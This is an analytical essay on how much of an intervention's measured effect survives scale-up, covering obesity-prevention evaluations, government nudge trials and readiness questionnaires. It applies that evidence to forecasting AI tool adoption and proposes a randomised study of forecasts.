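Health economists have no standard discount for scale-up, even though they have to forecast what a programme will achieve per dollar before a government buys it. Dalton, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *How Is Scale Incorporated Into the Economic Evaluation of Interventions*, examined 51 economic evaluations of 132 obesity-prevention measures. Only three of the modelled evaluations covered a measure already rolled out, and few of the 51 reduced the trial effect to allow for scale. Dalton and colleagues found no comprehensive guidance on how to do so. There is even less evidence on ways of scaling up. *Economic evaluations of scaling up strategies of evidence-based health interventions* found only 13 eligible studies among 8,936 search results.

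Some evaluations adjusted a programme's cost but not its effect. An evaluation of a Swedish programme for young children assumed that clinics would halve the length of the meetings without making them less effective. This lowered the estimated cost of preventing one unit of body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by height in metres squared) from €3,109 to €2,128. A company makes the same assumption when it budgets for half the AI training but expects the full productivity gain.

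The flat 50% comes from Brown, Ananthapavan and colleagues (2018), in *The Potential Cost-Effectiveness and Equity Impacts of Restricting Television Advertising*. They modelled an Australian ban on television advertising of unhealthy food before 9:30 pm. In the experiments they relied on, children ate more after seeing food advertisements, but nobody knew how much of that effect would occur at home. They applied a "crude adjustment factor" that assumed half of it would remain. They then reduced the estimate again because children who snack may eat less at meals. The second reduction did not double count the first, because the experiments measured snacking and eating less at dinner is a separate effect.

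The model predicted that the ban would lower children's average BMI by 0.352 units and save more in healthcare than it cost. In a worst case, with a harsher discount, a smaller starting effect and less viewing of broadcast television, the reduction was 0.13 units, and the ban still saved money. Brown and colleagues calculated that the ban would be worth its cost even if the effect were as small as 0.0004 units, almost 900 times smaller than the main estimate. Using a discount of 50% or 90% therefore made no difference to the decision, provided that advertising has some lasting effect on children's weight.

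Lane, Nathan and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation of a multi-strategy intervention that improves school-based physical activity*, based their discounts on evidence from their own earlier review of scaled-up programmes. Their programme helped Australian primary schools timetable more exercise, and in its trial each extra weekly minute cost the health service 29 Australian dollars per school. For a wider rollout, they proposed replacing the in-person training, which accounted for most of the cost, with an online course. They assumed that 60% of the effect would survive in the best case, which was the review's rounded median, and 25% in the worst, which was the bottom of its range.

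The cost fell to $13 a minute in the best case and rose to $32 in the worst. The cheaper version could be much better value than the original or slightly worse, depending on a figure taken from other programmes. The 60% may also be too optimistic, because the programmes in the review had not all lost their main training component. Showing both cases is still more useful to a health department than showing a single figure.

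WSIPP had the most detailed system of discounts but has begun to drop them. Its *Inventory of Evidence-Based, Research-Based, and Promising Programs for Adult Corrections* (2024) uses unadjusted effects for every new or updated analysis and keeps the old discounts only for programmes WSIPP has not yet revisited. WSIPP explains the change only in general terms, citing improved statistics and changing practice in the field. In one example from its *Estimating Program Effects Using Effect Sizes*, the discounts cut the average effect of a therapy for anxiety from 0.710 to 0.395 standard deviations, so dropping them would raise the forecast by 80%.

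With so little agreement on the right discount, the threshold calculation by Brown and colleagues is the part most worth copying for AI. Suppose a licence costs $300 a year for each developer, and the tool would be worth $10,000 a year to the firm if all of its potential turned into impact. The firm breaks even if 3% of that potential survives. At 5.6%, it gets $560 of value for its $300, but if that estimate is too high by a factor of 2.5, it gets only about $225 and loses money. Unlike the advertising ban, which was worthwhile under almost any discount, this purchase depends on the discount, so the firm would do better to try the tool on a few teams and measure the share that survives before it buys licences for everyone.

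## Whether implementation evidence makes forecasts better

A firm that tries a tool on a few teams can forecast its rollout from its own data. Most forecasters have only other people's results, and they can use these more easily to explain a disappointment than to predict one. If an AI tool achieves little, anyone who knows the stages of implementation can find one that went badly. Knowing the stages helps a forecaster only if it makes predictions more accurate. Few researchers have tested whether it does, and their best evidence comes from government letters and emails.

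### Forecasts of the nudge trials

DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges in journals with nudges in government, and asked 237 people to predict the results. About half were academics or graduate students, and about one in eight worked in a nudge team. The researchers told them how the trials had been chosen, showed them three example nudges, and told them that about 17% of people took the desired action without a nudge.

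| | Journal nudges (points) | Government nudges (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Median forecast, nudge-team staff | 3.3 | 1.95 | 59% |
| What the trials found | 8.7 | 1.4 | 16% |

Practical experience clearly helped people forecast the government trials. Researchers who had never run a field experiment predicted an effect of 5 points, those who had run at least five predicted 3.5, and the 28 people who worked in nudge teams predicted 1.95. The nudge-team staff did well because they had seen many government letters and knew that a letter changes few people's behavior, not because they understood scale-up. They expected nudges to keep 59% of their effect at scale, much as everyone else did, and they badly underestimated the journal results. DellaVigna and Linos conclude that each group extrapolated from the setting it knew best. Some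 of the staff may also have worked on the trials they were forecasting.

Applying the general discount from health programmes would have halved 8.7 to about 4.3 points, a slightly worse forecast than the median guess of people who used no rule. The results of a few dozen earlier government trials would have helped a great deal, because they would have shown directly that the usual effect was one or two points.

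Knowing the average effect did not help people much in identifying which nudges worked better. Each person also predicted the effects of the three example nudges, drawn from a set of 14. The median forecasts were somewhat higher for the nudges that worked better, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance, and it was no stronger among experienced forecasters. Fourteen nudges are too few to establish whether the relationship is real.

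In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed a much larger set of 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in a field did not make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. These findings are compatible with the nudge staff's success if accuracy comes from seeing results come in from the same kind of setting rather than from knowing a literature.

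Other evidence on expertise is mixed. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction month by month for a year. On average they did no better than simple statistical models, such as a historical mean, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Scientists with expertise in the subject they were predicting did better. So a forecast built from five estimated stages should have to beat a simple trend line before anyone pays for it.

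### Forecasts of what cities would adopt

Researchers and nudge-team members also predicted how often American cities would adopt the messages those cities had tested. DellaVigna and colleagues report an average forecast of 32%, close to the actual 27%. The forecasters were much worse at predicting which factors would affect adoption. They overestimated the effect of strong evidence, and they expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher where a city already sent the message, when the actual difference was 55 points.

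The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Larger errors raise the score more, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

| Forecast for the 73 trials | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 32% for every trial | 0.201 |
| 27% for every trial | 0.199 |
| 40% for existing messages, 29% for new ones | 0.179 |
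| 67% for existing messages, 12% for new ones | 0.137 |

The third row reproduces what the forecasters believed, an average of 32% with an 11-point difference. Replacing 32% with the true average barely improves the score, while knowing how much the existing message mattered improves it by about a third. The last row's score is optimistic because its two percentages come from the actual results, and they would do somewhat worse in a new set of cities.

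A measurement of which factor mattered in a similar setting helps a forecaster more than a persuasive account of why organisations resist change. It is easy to explain after the results why a city would reword an existing letter and forget a new one, but staff turnover, city size and the strength of the evidence were also plausible explanations beforehand, and each predicted little.

### How far a base rate goes

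A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. DellaVigna and colleagues list six other studies that measured adoption, so we can run a small test of base rates by predicting each study's adoption rate from the average of the others.

| Setting | What counted as adoption | Actual rate | Average of the other six | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car-rental company | Varying the price with the car's age | 0% | 34% | 34 |
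| Pakistani football makers | Using the less wasteful cutting method | 14% | 31% | 17 |
| USAID-funded projects | Reaching over a million people | 24% | 30% | 6 |
| American cities | Using a tested nudge | 27% | 29% | 2 |
| Brazilian municipalities | Sending a tax reminder letter | 36% | 28% | 8 |
| Indian textile plants | Share of recommended management practices in place nine years later | 46% | 26% | 20 |
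| Chinese policy experiments | National rollout after a regional trial | 54% | 25% | 29 |

For the American cities, this mechanical method gives 29%, which is closer to the actual rate than the 32% that people predicted. That was partly luck, since the method is off by 17 points on average. But a planner who assumed that every tested improvement would be adopted would be off by 71 points on average. Base rates are therefore useful for correcting extreme optimism, but they don't reliably distinguish a 15% case from a 45% case. The seven studies also define adoption so differently that averaging them is crude.

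### Whether readiness questionnaires predict anything

Implementation researchers have instruments for telling such cases apart. Many measure organisational readiness, meaning how willing and able an organisation's members are to make a particular change. Forecasters need measures with predictive validity, meaning that scores taken beforehand predict what later happens. Researchers can test this by scoring sites before a launch and later checking whether the higher-scoring sites did more.

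According to *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention* (Fagerström, Festin et al., 2026), most earlier studies measured organizational readiness without relating it to later outcomes, and the few that related the two had mixed results. Schools that scored higher on readiness delivered a smoking prevention programme more faithfully. Clinics that scored higher found a medication programme more acceptable and feasible, but not more appropriate. In American veterans' healthcare, readiness was associated with adoption of a dermatology app, but managers' ratings of readiness did not predict adoption of a programme to support carers.

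Fagerström and colleagues ran their own test in Sweden, published in October 2026. A private healthcare company was introducing MINISTOP, an app that helps parents of small children prevent obesity. Nurses offer the app at routine check-ups and register the parents who want it. Just after the introductory meeting, 83 nurses from 37 centres completed a questionnaire on six aspects of readiness, such as support from managers and readiness among colleagues. The researchers then counted the families each nurse registered over 19 weeks, adjusting for how many check-ups she had done. No aspect of readiness had a statistically significant association with registrations.

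In fairness to these questionnaires, the study was small. With 83 independent nurses, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.30 or larger. Nurses at the same centre resemble one another, so they aren't fully independent, and if each centre counted as one observation the threshold would be about 0.45. The questionnaire's reliability (the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences) was also as low as 0.56 for some aspects in earlier tests. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.30 (0.40 × √0.56).

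The estimates are also compatible with a useful effect. Nurses who rated their colleagues' readiness higher registered more families, with a ratio of 1.1 and a borderline p-value of 0.05. If that ratio applies to each point on the 0–10 scale, a nurse who rated readiness five points higher would register about 1.6 times as many families (1.1⁵).

Another defence is that the sites were already willing. The company had decided to introduce the app at all 77 of its centres, and the study covered nurses at the 48 that began in 2023. Readiness may matter most for whether an organisation starts at all, and a study of organisations that have already started cannot detect that. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who will score most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

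These replies explain why the study might have missed a real relationship, but they do not show that one exists. Forecasters also often face the same restricted sample, since they want to know how much an AI tool will be used at companies that have already bought it. Strong predictors can show up even in small samples. The city study had only 73 trials, yet adoption was 67% when the city already sent the message and 12% when it did not. Until a readiness questionnaire predicts adoption about as well, it is better used as a checklist of problems to fix than as a source of probabilities.

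Instruments designed for AI are at an earlier stage. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes judging whether a public institution is ready for a particular AI system under five headings, including who can review its outputs and who will pay for it after the pilot. The headings come from two projects in one large school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that staff can refer those who may need help. Its developers collected data and built an early model within two months, then spent over six more months getting approval and access at other schools. The other project, which analyses recordings of children reading, began after an earlier idea failed because the data for it did not exist.

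Both projects stalled before a wide rollout, so they cannot show whether the five headings would have distinguished them from successful projects. Legara and colleagues say they have not validated the framework as a predictor. Forecasters can still use their report that the approvals took at least three times as long as collecting the first data and building the first model.

### AI forecasts that treat deployment separately

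Many AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts little effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

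The review found no model with validated parameters that links technical capability to changes in society. Even the first step, from coding ability to programmers' productivity, is hard to model. The review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked. Its conclusion still fits the rest of the evidence, because validation requires past forecasts that someone has scored.

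Several forecasts include part of the path from benchmark scores to real-world impact. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, first estimates when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. It then adds time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work at an AI company, such as handling very large codebases and working without outside feedback. The forecasters estimated the time for each gap largely by judgement. The model's target is an AI system that programs better than the best humans inside an AI company, so it does not cover adoption and use by other firms. It therefore leaves out most of what implementation researchers study.

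Epoch AI's GATE model goes further by combining a forecast of AI capability with a model of the whole economy. In the model, computing power determines how many tasks AI can automate, and automation affects output and investment. Any such model has to assume how soon firms automate a task once AI can do it. Adoption studies are a natural source for that assumption, but the rates they report range from 0% to 54%.

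Expert surveys can separate the stages by asking about each one. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts about capabilities, adoption and impact. In its first published results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. The question is about ability, so the answers don't predict when firms will replace workers.

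The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment time in one passage and treat the 69-year gap as an effect of wording in another. Wording seems the more likely cause, because the gap was 104 years in a survey only a year earlier. Forecasters should not use the gap as an estimate of how long deployment takes.

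### AI forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts of what AI systems can do have often been too cautious. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters in his project were furthest off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at around 30% or lower, and another quarter at around 81% or higher. If AI does solve one by then, a forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 and a forecast of 81% would get 0.04, where lower is better.

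Forecasts of how much AI helps its users have been too optimistic. Before METR's early-2025 trial with programmers, economists expected AI to cut task time by 39%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The economists probably reasoned from how well models wrote code, which is weak evidence of how much time developers spend checking that code in projects they know well.

Forecasts of adoption are rarer. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within the next six months. In 2024 Kathryn Bonney and colleagues at the bureau reported that the answers implied about 6.6% of firms would be using AI by early that autumn. A logistic curve through the bureau's figures for September 2023 and August 2025 gives about 6.2% for September 2024, so the firms were only slightly too optimistic. They knew their own plans and were looking just a few months ahead.

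Other forecasts cannot be checked yet. Executives in four countries predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, and researchers will be able to compare that prediction with the firms' accounts by about 2029.

These errors can cancel out, so using implementation evidence to correct only one of them can make a forecast worse. Suppose an AI tool could save a worker 40 hours a year, but only 10% of that is achieved in practice, so the true saving is 4 hours. A forecaster who estimates that the tool could save 20 hours and that 20% of that is achieved in practice also gets 4 hours. If she then reads the implementation literature and corrects only the share to 10%, her forecast falls to 2 hours, half the true saving. Correcting for the effect lost in practice reliably improves forecasts only when the estimate of the tool's capability is also up to date.

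### Whether AI belongs with past technologies

People who forecast without implementation base rates tend to expect too much, which is the case for using them. DellaVigna and Vivalt found this across dozens of research projects, and the forecasters in METR's trial made the same mistake about AI. Forecasters who follow AI closely also see far more of what models can do than of what happens to software after a company buys it. Similarly, academics in the nudge survey knew the journal papers better than the government trials.

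Sarma and colleagues set out the opposing argument that AI differs too much from the reference class, the past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A sufficiently capable system could adapt itself to an organisation, solve the problems that hold up its own deployment and learn on the job, which reading programmes and electric motors could not do. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI that automates part of research speeds up further progress, so the pace of past technologies would be a poor guide. Others reply that regulation, liability, physical infrastructure and public opposition slow adoption however capable the system is.

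Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence will settle the disagreement, because both sides can explain the same data. For example, nearly flat productivity could mean that the technology is slow to have an effect, or that productivity is in the dip that comes before a large gain.

The dispute is easier to test when the claim is about particular stages. If AI systems can fit themselves into an organisation, uses that need a new workflow should catch up with uses that fit an existing one, and the gap between 12% and 67% in the cities should shrink, although managers' willingness to approve the change would still be a limit. If AI systems can't do this, the gap should persist as models improve. AI adoption could also exceed the old base rates without any change in existing organisations, because firms founded around AI have no old routine to replace. Studies of how clinics, schools and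 city departments adopt things leave these firms out.

Implementation base rates can also be wrong because they come from a different kind of adopter, regardless of how capable the AI is. Attackers took up ARTEX within weeks, and a forecaster who had applied city departments' adoption rate to them would have been badly wrong. The relevant past cases for attackers are earlier hacking tools, so forecasters have to choose a reference class by who is adopting as well as by what they are adopting.

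### A test that would settle it

Researchers could test the value of implementation evidence directly by giving it to some forecasters and withholding it from others. They would recruit companies about to roll out an AI tool and prepare two files on each. The basic file would contain the tool's benchmark scores, the vendor's description, and the company's size and industry. The fuller file would add data on the stages, taken from a short pilot:

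- the share of the tool's output that staff accepted without major changes
- the share of invited staff who used it every week
- whether it fits software and routines the staff already use
- whether people kept using it after the training ended.

Each forecaster would see basic files for some companies and fuller files for others, assigned at random. Before each launch, forecasters would register predictions of whether at least half of the licensed staff will be using the tool weekly a year later, and how many hours it will be saving. To measure the hours saved, each company would give the tool to randomly chosen teams first and compare them with teams still waiting. The study would also compare the forecasters' predictions with two mechanical forecasts, one that uses the same base rate for every company and one that multiplies the stages together.

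The forecasts should stay hidden from the companies until the end because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasts change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the whole industry planned around. A manager who learned that forecasters expected 15% of her staff to use a tool might hire a trainer or cancel the project.

The city data suggest that the study would need roughly 100 deployments to show reliably that forecasts of 67% and 12% beat a uniform 27%, and roughly 400 to show an improvement half as large. Predicting quantities, such as hours saved, might require fewer deployments because quantities carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes. Collecting the forecasts would be the easy part, since DellaVigna and Vivalt already have a platform that has collected forecasts for 100 projects.

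If the fuller files led to clearly better scores, implementation evidence would be worth including in AI forecasts. If the scores were equal, collecting the stage data would not have been worth the effort, at least for prediction. If forecasters who relied on past base rates repeatedly guessed too low, particularly for agents that set themselves up, that would be good evidence that AI no longer fits the reference class. Because models change every few months, the researchers would have to repeat the study with a new set of companies a year later to see whether the stage data still helped.

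The hardest part would be recruiting companies that will let outsiders publish a failed rollout. If only confident companies took part, the study would have the same weakness as the Swedish one, and its forecasters would never see the cases where implementation evidence might help most.
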